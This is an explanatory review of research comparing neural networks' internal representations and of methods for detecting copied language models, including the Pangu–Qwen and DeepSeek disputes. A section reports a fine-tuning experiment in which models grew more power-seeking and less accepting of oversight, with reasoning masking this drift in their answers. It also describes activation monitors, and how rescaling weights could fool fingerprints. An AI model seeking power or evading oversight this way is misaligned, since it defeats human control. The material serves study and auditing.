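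To tell these explanations apart, You and colleagues needed a global measure that disregards distances. They used a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. One way to build it is to go through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest, linking two inputs only if no chain of links already joins them. A tree for *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. The trees have two of their five links in common for the trios (*b*–*c* and *e*–*f*) and three for the pairs.

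They then made a second version of both measures that also takes distances into account. Each shared neighbour or link counts as

exp(−|log D_x − log D_y| / τ),

where D_x and D_y are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for the models' overall scale. Here τ sets the tolerance and has nothing to do with the τ in the shuffling correction. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, as 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and as 0.00007 when τ is 0.01.

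You and colleagues tested the same 204 combinations of models and applied the shuffling correction throughout. When distances did not have to agree, both measures generally rose with model size, and every combination scored above chance. The next table shows what remained of the average scores when distances had to agree.

| Tolerance (τ) | Nearest-neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
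| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter formula is bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Their more important evidence is that scores also rose less with model size as the tolerance shrank, at both the local and global scales. Statistical tests within families of models confirmed this. The local and global results differed mainly at the strictest setting, a τ of 0.0001, where 89.7% of combinations were still above chance for neighbours but only 40.2% for trees. The pattern was similar with a distance measure that allows for curvature in the arrangement of the inputs, and in 143 combinations of video and language models.

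The results are good evidence that the use of distances matters more than Gröger and colleagues' account suggested, but they don't show that the distances differ greatly. At a tolerance of 1, a link whose two lengths differ by about 17% counts as 0.856, so the 85.6% in the table is compatible with modest differences. Whether 17% is small depends on how much the distances vary within each model, since a difference of that size could reorder many neighbours if most inputs are about equally far apart.

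The case for global convergence is weaker, because a spanning tree contains a lot of local information. Unless there are ties, the tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Two inputs share a link if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least *n*/2 of the tree's *n* − 1 links are of this kind, which is more than half. Two models could therefore have similar trees mainly because inputs tend to have the same nearest neighbours in both.

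The scores are consistent with this, since spanning-tree overlap and nearest-neighbour overlap ranked the 204 combinations almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. note that individual links may be short, but call the tree global because together they connect every input. Scoring only the links that join separate clusters would test more directly whether models agree on the larger arrangement.

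### What remains agreed

Neither paper disputes that vision and language models organise related inputs in partly similar ways. Both also find that larger or more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, even after correcting for width and depth, and that any convergence in exact distances is much weaker. Both accept that raw CKA scores cannot be compared across models of different sizes. Their remaining disagreement is whether the shared structure extends beyond neighbourhoods.

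The evidence for these points of agreement is limited. Both teams used 1,024 Wikipedia captions and largely the same models, so the second paper is more a reanalysis with better-matched measures than an independent replication. The language models in the main test also date from 2023 or earlier. Shuffling is a weak test, because it shows only whether two models' responses to the same inputs have anything in common. A score above that baseline doesn't show that two models are more alike than any other two competent models would be.

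The reason neighbourhoods converge is still unknown, and greater ability is only one possible explanation. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task and measured how well closeness in one network predicted closeness in the other. The networks always became more alike with cleaner data, but not always with more data.

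Umar and Laio derived a formula for the correlation between what two simple linear networks learn. If signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 when there are half as many training examples as input features. It falls to 0 when there are as many examples as features, because the networks then fit the noise in their own samples. It rises to 0.5 with twice as many examples as features and to 0.9 with ten times as many. Networks trained on real data showed a similar dip, and those that agreed more with each other did not always handle new inputs better. Greater similarity between two large models could therefore partly reflect the quality and quantity of their training data.

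## Can two models match in behaviour but not inside, or the reverse?

Researchers often compare activations to try to predict how models will behave on untested inputs. This works only if a model's behaviour and its internal representation constrain each other, and often they do so only weakly.

### One function, many internal representations

Suppose a small network with a hidden layer of two neurons takes two numbers and outputs their sum. Version 1 copies the numbers into the hidden layer, then adds them. Version 2 does the same, except that it multiplies the first number by 10 on the way into the hidden layer and by 0.1 on the way out.

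| Input | Hidden layer, version 1 | Hidden layer, version 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| B = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| C = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 2 |

The two versions always give equal outputs, but their hidden layers differ. In version 1, C is as close to A as to B, while in version 2, C is ten times as far from B as from A. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.80. The reverse is also possible. A third network could keep version 1's hidden layer but subtract the second number instead of adding it. Its CKA with version 1 would be 1, but its outputs would be 1, −1 and 0.

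Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which a network of this type can solve a task. Their networks compute W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so Q can rearrange the hidden layer without affecting the output. (In the example, Q multiplies the first neuron by 10.) The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights ignore it or cancel it. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. The network still gave the right output for every item.

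The proofs assume two layers with no nonlinear step between them, weights that achieve the lowest possible squared error, and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They assume nothing about the data or the training method. The theory therefore describes all the solutions but doesn't predict which one training will find.

Braun and colleagues prove that the networks least affected by random errors in their weights have hidden layers that the training data determine completely, apart from rotation and reflection. With suitably scaled errors, the expected damage grows with the total of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights. This total is 6 for version 1 and about 203 for version 2. The lowest possible total is about 4.9, which a network reaches only if its hidden layer stores nothing but the sum, so that A and B have identical activations.

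Resistance to noisy inputs and accuracy on new data don't determine the hidden layer in this way. Two networks may therefore have similar hidden layers because training favoured small weights in both, and not simply because they perform the same task. In simulations, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on the type of solution each network used, and less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

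Nonlinear networks can also differ inside while behaving the same, although nobody has a complete list of their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label stayed the same for every training image. They held only the labels fixed, so the probabilities it assigned to them may have changed.

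### Nearly equal probabilities

A language model gives a probability for every token, which reveals more about its last layer than a single answer would. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last layer's activations for prompt x, g(y) is a list of weights belonging to token y, and the sum covers all tokens y′. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every prompt, the last-layer activations of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. CCA would therefore score them as identical, though CKA might not.

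This theorem requires the two models' last layers to have the same number of neurons, and the activations and token weights to use every dimension of the layer. A neuron that carries information but has no effect on the output would violate the second condition.

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. For example, one model's tokens could be arrows around a circle, with the activations for each prompt pointing towards its most likely token. A second model could have the same tokens in a different order, with its activations moved to match. If the arrows are long, both models are almost certain of the same token for every prompt. In a simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between two such models from 0.89 to 0.0001,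 but the average correlation found by CCA was never above 0.001.

KL divergence misses the difference because it gives little weight to improbable tokens. Suppose two models answer the question about the capital of France as follows:

| Model | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9998 | 0.00019 | 0.00001 |
| Second | 0.9998 | 0.00001 | 0.00019 |

The KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.0005, and a customer would have to ask thousands of times to notice any difference. But the first model gives Lyon 19 times the probability of Rome, and the second does the reverse. The distance between their raw scores, or *logits*, is about 4.2.

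In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that two models with a small enough logit distance must have similar last layers. If no token's probability is ever below τ, a small KL divergence also limits the logit distance:

(logit distance)² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] × KL divergence.

This limit is of little use for a language model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so τ can't exceed 1/128,256 and the multiplier is at least 71 million. The choice of measure also matters when one model learns from another's outputs. In experiments with images, student models trained to minimise KL divergence could match their teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a simple linear classifier could read from the teacher's activations. Students trained on logits preserved more of these concepts.

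Evidence from separately trained networks supports a weaker claim than the theorem's. Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 paper describes two image classifiers with almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18). One placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses, and the average CCA correlation between their representations was 0.55. But their probabilities were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the example shows only that equally good models can differ inside. The last layer also had only two neurons for ten categories, which limited how the categories could be arranged. All these results concern the last layer, and the theory does not yet cover earlier ones.

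### Similar activations, different predictions

Training image classifiers on pictures altered to mislead them can make them robust, meaning that small changes to the pixels seldom change their answers. In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks trained for the same task have very similar internal representations, whatever their design. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested whether such networks also make the same predictions.

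On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, more robust networks had more similar activations in the layer before the final classifier, but their predicted labels matched less often. On two smaller collections, most measures showed no clear link between robustness and internal similarity.

Klabunde and colleagues tested whether highly robust networks have similar activations for most photographs but different ones for those they disagree about. They measured similarity separately for the photographs on which pairs of networks agreed and those on which they disagreed. By three global measures, including CKA and Procrustes, activations were *more* similar for the photographs on which the networks disagreed. By a nearest-neighbour measure, they were slightly less similar for those photographs, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten.

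The higher global scores may not mean much. CKA tends to rise with fewer inputs, so the two groups' scores are comparable only if the groups are about the same size. CKA also depends on how widely the inputs in each group are spread. More importantly, neither kind of measure showed a loss of similarity large enough to explain the disagreements.

The networks' disagreement seems to come from the final classifier. Klabunde and colleagues removed it from each network and trained a new one on the same activations. The networks then agreed more often, even though the new classifiers were less accurate. The original classifiers had apparently drawn different boundaries even though the networks arranged the photographs similarly. A small shift in a boundary can change the label of a photograph near it without any change in the activations.

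### Joining two networks together

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher connects the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B with a simple, usually linear, layer called the *stitch*, and trains only the stitch. If the combined network is at least as accurate as B, researchers usually conclude that A and B are compatible at that point. Many have also inferred that the two networks capture similar information.

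Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this inference on networks they knew to use different information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to recognise the colours and ignore the digits. They stitched the first layers of the colour network to the last layers of the digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same colour. The combination was more accurate than the digit network alone at every layer they tried.

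The colour network's activations might still have encoded the digit's shape, even though the network didn't need it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images with no digits. They also replaced the first network with clusters of random numbers, one cluster for each category.

| Source of activations | Last layers taken from | Position of the stitch | Accuracy with stitch | Second network's usual accuracy |
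|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network shown plain colours | Digit classifier | Every layer tested | 100% | 99.0% |
| Clusters of random numbers | ImageNet classifier | Before the fourth block | 100% | 76.1% |
| Clusters of random numbers | ImageNet classifier | Before the first block | 4.8% | 76.1% |
| Network shown ten kinds of photograph | Birdsong classifier | Before the final layer | 88.4% | 78.0% |

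Stitching can succeed in these cases because it only has to match clusters. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, some linear map will send them to any ten points. A stitch can therefore send "red" to where the digit network represents zeros, even though red does not resemble zero. Smith and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since accuracy fell when they made the random clusters overlap more. They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

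In the experiments with plain colours, random numbers and birdsong, the training labels determined which clusters the stitch paired. Researchers who stitch two networks trained for the same task don't normally supply such an arbitrary pairing. The experiment with coloured digits followed the standard procedure, so it is the strongest evidence against relying on that procedure. A failed stitch isn't conclusive either, because training may not have found a suitable map.

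Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they alter random noise until it produces nearly the same activations in network A as the real image does. They train the stitch on these altered images, with network B's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. For example, a colour network might respond the same way to a red blur and a 0 on a red background. The digit network would not detect a 0 in the blur, so the stitch could not learn to map red to 0.

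Networks that rely on different cues seem less compatible under this test. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective standard for the correct result, and they judge the method by whether it gives sensible answers in cases like Smith and colleagues'.

### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan tested whether a language model's answers and activations change together after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of examples. He used Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such reasoning phase. He fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, which he calls the *dose*, while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of harmful advice from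 the effect of fine-tuning in general.

The main test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task did not require. Another 30 were about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 were harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate model labelled the replies. *Drift* here means the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable replies.

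Every version of each model answered all the questions twice as a null test, because any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On the self-interest questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. On self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. The labelling model caused only 2–16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve the test more than finding a better labelling model.

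Kaplan took the internal readings with a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). The method finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates replies showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from replies that don't. The reading is how far fine-tuning has moved the model along that direction. The table gives each internal reading as a percentage of the shift at the 100% dose.

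| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen, self-interest drift with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, self-interest drift with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Qwen, harmful medical answers with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
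| Qwen, harmful medical answers with reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful. At 75% harmful answers, the 90% interval for its self-interest drift lay within 3 points of zero. With reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable self-interest answers 30 points less often than the reference. Llama drifted by 19 points at 75% harmful answers and 31 at 100%.

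The internal readings and the answers given without reasoning shifted together, but not in exact proportion. At the 75% dose, both had reached 71% of their full shift. At the 50% dose, the internal readings had reached 49% and the answers only 35%.

The readings also respond to harmless changes. When Kaplan trained Qwen only on correct advice, the model's power-seeking reading moved by about twice the extra shift that harmful advice produced, but its self-interest answers got no worse. *Trait-space Monitoring* advises treating its seven traits as a joint set of coordinates rather than as separate tests of each behaviour. An auditor who saw only a shift in the power-seeking reading would not know whether the model had become more power-seeking.

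An overall behavioural score would not have shown the change even at the 100% dose. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour. The combined share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, but the share fell by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for acceptance of oversight. Kaplan had picked these two because they changed most, so he wrote new questions for the main experiments. On the new questions, the share fell by 12 points for self-interest, while the result for oversight with reasoning on was too uncertain to rely on.

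### Had the model drifted?

Kaplan concludes that the drift "had been there all along" and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. This is a fair description of the weights at the 75% dose, because they were the same in both tests and turning off reasoning was enough to produce the worse answers. Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money, so a safety test with reasoning on would falsely reassure them.

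One could also say that the system as deployed had not drifted, because it includes the reasoning as well as the weights, and the reasoning was working as intended. A customer who always ran the 75% version with full reasoning would have seen almost no change in self-interest, and harmful answers to about 2% of medical questions instead of 42%.

Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning switched off, so they can't settle the question. They show the model's state as it reads a prompt, before any reasoning, so they should resemble its direct answers more than its reasoned ones. If someone measured the activations after the reasoning, just before the answer, they might find much less change, and the model's behaviour and internal state would then agree in both settings.

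Whether the drift is "hidden" when Qwen reasons depends on how reasoning suppresses it. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. If so, "hidden" is misleading, because the training hardly affected how Qwen answers after reasoning. Alternatively, reasoning may let the model's earlier safety training override what it has just learned. Kaplan found little sign of deliberate concealment, since less than 2% of replies had unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer.

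At the 75% dose, allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the model usually reached the limit before it finished reasoning. In another run, replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, but this effect is less certain. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

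Until then, reporting both results with their settings is more accurate than giving a single verdict on the model. The result without reasoning matters more for deciding whether to release the weights, because users can change the setting. The result with reasoning matters more for a hospital that can guarantee full reasoning, but the guarantee has to cover long replies too. The main tests discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at the 75% dose.

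The evidence comes from two small models, two topics (the other was financial advice) and one fine-tuning method. Most doses had only one training run, so the dose at which drift appears despite reasoning could lie outside the 75% to 90% range. Readings from different servers varied by up to 3 points, too little to explain a drop of 30 but enough to hide a small drift with reasoning on. The questions looked like test questions, and Kaplan did not study models that deliberately behave better when tested. He cites an experiment in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave harmful answers with reasoning on after training on entirely harmful data. That agrees with his result at the 100% dose, but nobody has tested whether reasoning suppresses the effects of lower doses in larger models.

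## What shows that one model was copied from another?

Kaplan made the fine-tuned copies himself, so he knew which model each one came from. A developer who suspects a rival of copying has to infer the model's origin from the finished model, and copying is only one of several reasons two models can resemble each other.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, resembles other models for several reasons. It began as a copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with the same weights. DeepSeek then trained it on answers written by its own, much larger model R1, a practice known as *distillation*, which gave it R1's way of reasoning. It also resembles unrelated models, because most developers train on similar text with similar methods.

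Copying a model's weights leaves traces in the copy's weights, but distillation may not, because the student model may have started from different weights. The evidence then has to come from the outputs, which can also be similar because both models were trained on some of the same data.

### The accusation against Huawei

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a "mixture of experts" model in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Soon afterwards a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They suspected *upcycling*, in which a developer copies an ordinary model's weights into a mixture of experts and continues training.

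Their fingerprint uses the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens. It has four matrices of weights, called query, key, value and output. For each matrix in each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation σ of all its weights, which measures how widely they are spread. This gives four sequences per model, with one number for each layer. They normalised each sequence,

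(σ − average of the sequence) / standard deviation of the sequence,

and correlated it with the matching sequence from the other model. If one model had fewer layers, they stretched its sequence by interpolation. (The normalisation makes the curves easier to compare by eye but doesn't affect the result, because a correlation already ignores average and scale.)

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. Among 12 models from several developers, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, but those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

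Yoon and colleagues also checked models whose history is public. The fingerprint of Llama-3.1-70B barely changed when Nvidia fine-tuned the model. The most relevant case was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. Its patterns remained similar to those of the smaller model.

### What the fingerprint discards

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the fingerprint reduces about 14 billion weights to 192 numbers. Shuffling all the weights within each attention matrix would ruin the model but leave its fingerprint unchanged. Two models can therefore have the same fingerprint even if they have no working components in common.

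Unrelated models can also have a high correlation if their weights follow a similar trend. Suppose the standard deviations of the weights in four layers are 0.020, 0.022, 0.026 and 0.032 in one model, and 0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.016 in another. The correlation is 0.98, although the sequences share only a rise with depth. If many developers' training methods produce such trends, the baseline will be high, which may be why it was 0.3 to 0.7 rather than close to zero.

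Someone who wanted to hide a copy could easily change the fingerprint. In a model of Qwen2.5's design, doubling the query weights and biases in one layer and halving the key weights and biases leaves every output the same, but it doubles the standard deviation of the query weights and halves that of the key weights. By choosing a different factor for each layer, they could give the query sequence any shape, including that of an innocent developer's model, because the normalisation only removes a factor that is the same in every layer.

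So a correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to prove copying. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, many of which share a model, and that is too few to estimate how often unrelated models would reach 0.927. Agreement across all four matrices makes coincidence less likely, as does the similarity that Yoon and colleagues found in the feed-forward parts of the two networks. But they didn't calculate the probability of such a match occurring by chance.

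Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Zhang Yushuo (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, reports that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend hardware. The lab acknowledged using some code from other open-source models and said it had followed their licences and marked the copyright. A developer can use borrowed code with weights trained from scratch, so shared code does not show that the weights were copied. On the weights, Reuters quoted the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models".

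### Lining up the neurons

Ruichong Zhang's re-analysis in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (2025) keeps far more of the weights. His method, MDIR, starts with the table a model uses to convert each token into a list of numbers. The vocabularies of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B share 101,486 tokens, and both models use 5,120 numbers per token. MDIR finds the rotation that best fits one model's table to the other's, as the Procrustes distance does for activations.

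The best rotation between unrelated models should mix all 5,120 columns together, whereas each column of a copy should correspond to a single column of the original, even if the copyist changed their order. MDIR therefore looks for the one-to-one pairing of columns that agrees best with the rotation, and scores the agreement. A perfect match scores *n*, the number of columns.

The null hypothesis is that the models' weights are unrelated, so that every rotation is equally likely. The probability that a particular pairing would score *c* or more is then about e^(−*c*²/2). Since MDIR picks the best of *n*! possible pairings, Zhang multiplies by that number:

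*p* ≈ *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2).

This allows for the search, much as Gröger and colleagues allowed for picking the best pair of layers.

With 5,120 columns, *n*! is about e^38,600. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B scored 3,862, about three-quarters of the maximum, which makes the other factor about e^(−7,460,000). The resulting p-value is about 10^(−3,222,373). A score of about 278 would have reached Zhang's detection threshold of 2 × 10^(−23).

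The exponent may be inaccurate. Zhang warns that rounding errors could, in an unlucky case, halve the score. Even then, the p-value would be about 10^(−793,000), so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

A tiny p-value rules out chance, but copying is not the only other explanation. Zhang trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two collections of text. Models with the same starting weights lined up clearly even when trained on different texts, while models with different starting weights did not line up even when trained on the same text. MDIR therefore detects a common origin, including shared random starting weights, but not shared training data. In principle, two developers who used the same design, software and random seed could get a positive result without either copying the other.

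The four models had only 291 million parameters each and were trained on at most about 12 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what commercial models are trained on. But tests on large models agree with the result. MDIR found no significant relationship between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two independently developed mixture-of-experts models, or between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It did detect models known to be related, and it identified which 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers Meta had kept when it cut the model down to make Llama-3.2-1B.

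The first version of Zhang's paper concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. The current version lists it only as a model "of unclear origin". The measured alignment is still hard to explain without a common origin. It is much stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.927, because a similar trend across layers could not produce the alignment.

MDIR gives the same score whichever order the two models are compared in, so it cannot show which was copied from the other. For that, Zhang relied on the release dates, which put Pangu Pro MoE about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. A common origin also does not show that anyone broke the law, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial reuse if the new developer keeps the required notices. The dispute is therefore mainly about credit and whether Huawei gave a true account of how it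 trained Pangu Pro MoE.

### Activations, weights and the same measure

Zhang also compared fingerprints on LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated language models.

| Method | What it compares | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations, by CKA | 0.896 |
| Yoon and colleagues' fingerprint | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 |
| MDIR | Weights, after lining up the neurons | 1.000 |

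An AUC, even one as high as 0.896, measures only how well a method ranks related pairs above unrelated ones. Accusing someone of copying a model also requires a threshold, which for REEF is usually 0.5. When Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this threshold to 56 models from seven families in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, REEF classified every unrelated pair as related.

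Part of the problem is that wider layers inflate CKA scores. REEF compares activations for only 200 prompts, and for layers of 8,192 neurons the earlier formula, *d*/(*n* + *d*), predicts a score of 0.976 for unrelated random activations. Tang and colleagues measured the same score, and a corrected version of CKA reduced it to 0.001.

Even with the correction, the method failed on trained models. Corrected scores for seven models with no common origin averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. Some of the similarity therefore came from the models' designs and the prompts, and training added more. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher with Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with the chat version made from its own weights (0.674).

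Activations can still provide evidence of descent if they are represented in a way that better suits the question. Tang and colleagues' method, TrFP, records how much each layer changes the activations for a given prompt, how this amount differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activations have moved in total. It uses only lengths, so reordering the neurons has no effect. The table compares TrFP with REEF and PCS, an older method that compares weights position by position. All three use a threshold of 0.5.

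| Method | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

TrFP's perfect result is less conclusive than it looks. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only 21 combinations of families, so they amount to far fewer than 672 independent tests.

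*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses CKA, but on weights. It matches up the two models' weight matrices, then compares them with a corrected version of CKA. This method correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including models that developers had pruned, upcycled or trained much further. With only 90 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even so, the result differs sharply from REEF's, though both use essentially the same similarity measure. CKA on activations mostly detects that two models have learned to organise text in similar ways, which unrelated models also do, while CKA on aligned weights detects whether they have the same weights.

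Some fingerprints based on activations work because they depend on the order of the neurons. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) averaged each model's activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and used the direction from one average to the other as the model's fingerprint. The fingerprints of independently trained models had similarities close to 0. Such models have their neurons in unrelated orders, so the similarities would be close to 0 even if the models refused harmful requests in the same way. For the same reason, someone who reordered a stolen model's neurons could probably defeat the test.

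Xu and Sheng tested several models, including DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama. Its similarity was between 0.53 and 0.63 to four other descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.33 to a heavily pruned one. They attribute the low scores to distillation, which they say does not preserve the original parameters. But DeepSeek had started from Llama's weights, which probably explains why the similarity was still well above zero. The fingerprint shows where the weights came from, but not that R1 wrote the training examples.

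### Shared mistakes

When a model is offered only as a service, outsiders have to look for evidence of copying in its answers. Competent models share correct answers, so *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for unusual mistakes. The method is named after the technique scholars use to trace handwritten copies of a text through inherited variants.

Stemma asks the original model multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that the model consistently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options. It favours mistakes that the model makes confidently and that an unrelated model does not make. The score is how often the suspected copy gives the same wrong answers. In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B repeated 39 of the original's 40 answers, while Qwen3-1.7B repeated 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, they repeated 32 and 21.

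Across 770 pairs, Stemma's AUC was 0.967, compared with 0.516 to 0.665 for four rival methods that also use only outputs. Much of this gap came from the format of the prompts. Many of the original models received plain text, while the suspects received prompts in a chat format, which changed the wording of their replies. When both received plain text, the best rival's AUC rose to 0.988 and Stemma's was 0.965. Reducing each reply to the chosen option makes the comparison less sensitive to format, but not always more accurate.

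Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. As with Bruckner's test, most flags would be wrong if only one suspect in 100 were a descendant. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

A p-value from comparing outputs can also be weaker evidence than it appears. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a list of possible ancestors and test whether all of them are equally far from the suspect model. If not, they move the closest one to the set of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. When a list of 50 contained two true ancestors, the final set included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

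The proof limits the chance of missing a true ancestor, which is useful for screening, but it gives less protection against flagging a model that isn't one. The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally distant from the suspect, which is rarely true of unrelated models. A candidate that shares some training data with the suspect could be significantly closer than the others without being its ancestor, and with enough prompts the test would flag it.

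### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's models?

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models, but did not publish that evidence. In March, Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that 74.2% of the R1 texts it tested matched the style of OpenAI's models.

Copyleaks had trained three classifiers to attribute texts to one of four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's. It counted a match only if all three agreed. On new texts from the four families, 99.88% of the unanimous attributions were correct. That figure does not apply to R1, which belongs to none of the four families. The classifiers were wrong whenever they attributed R1's texts to OpenAI, but the error may still be evidence about how R1 was trained.

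Judging whether a model was copied from OpenAI's requires knowing how often the classifiers attribute text to OpenAI when it comes from a model that never learned from OpenAI's. A classifier uses whatever features separate the families it knows. If Claude, Gemini and Llama seldom use a certain kind of heading and OpenAI's models often do, any new model that often uses them will look like OpenAI's. The classifiers don't assign every unfamiliar model to OpenAI, though. Copyleaks tested others, and for Microsoft's Phi-4 the three classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of texts, which Copyleaks took as a sign of independent training.

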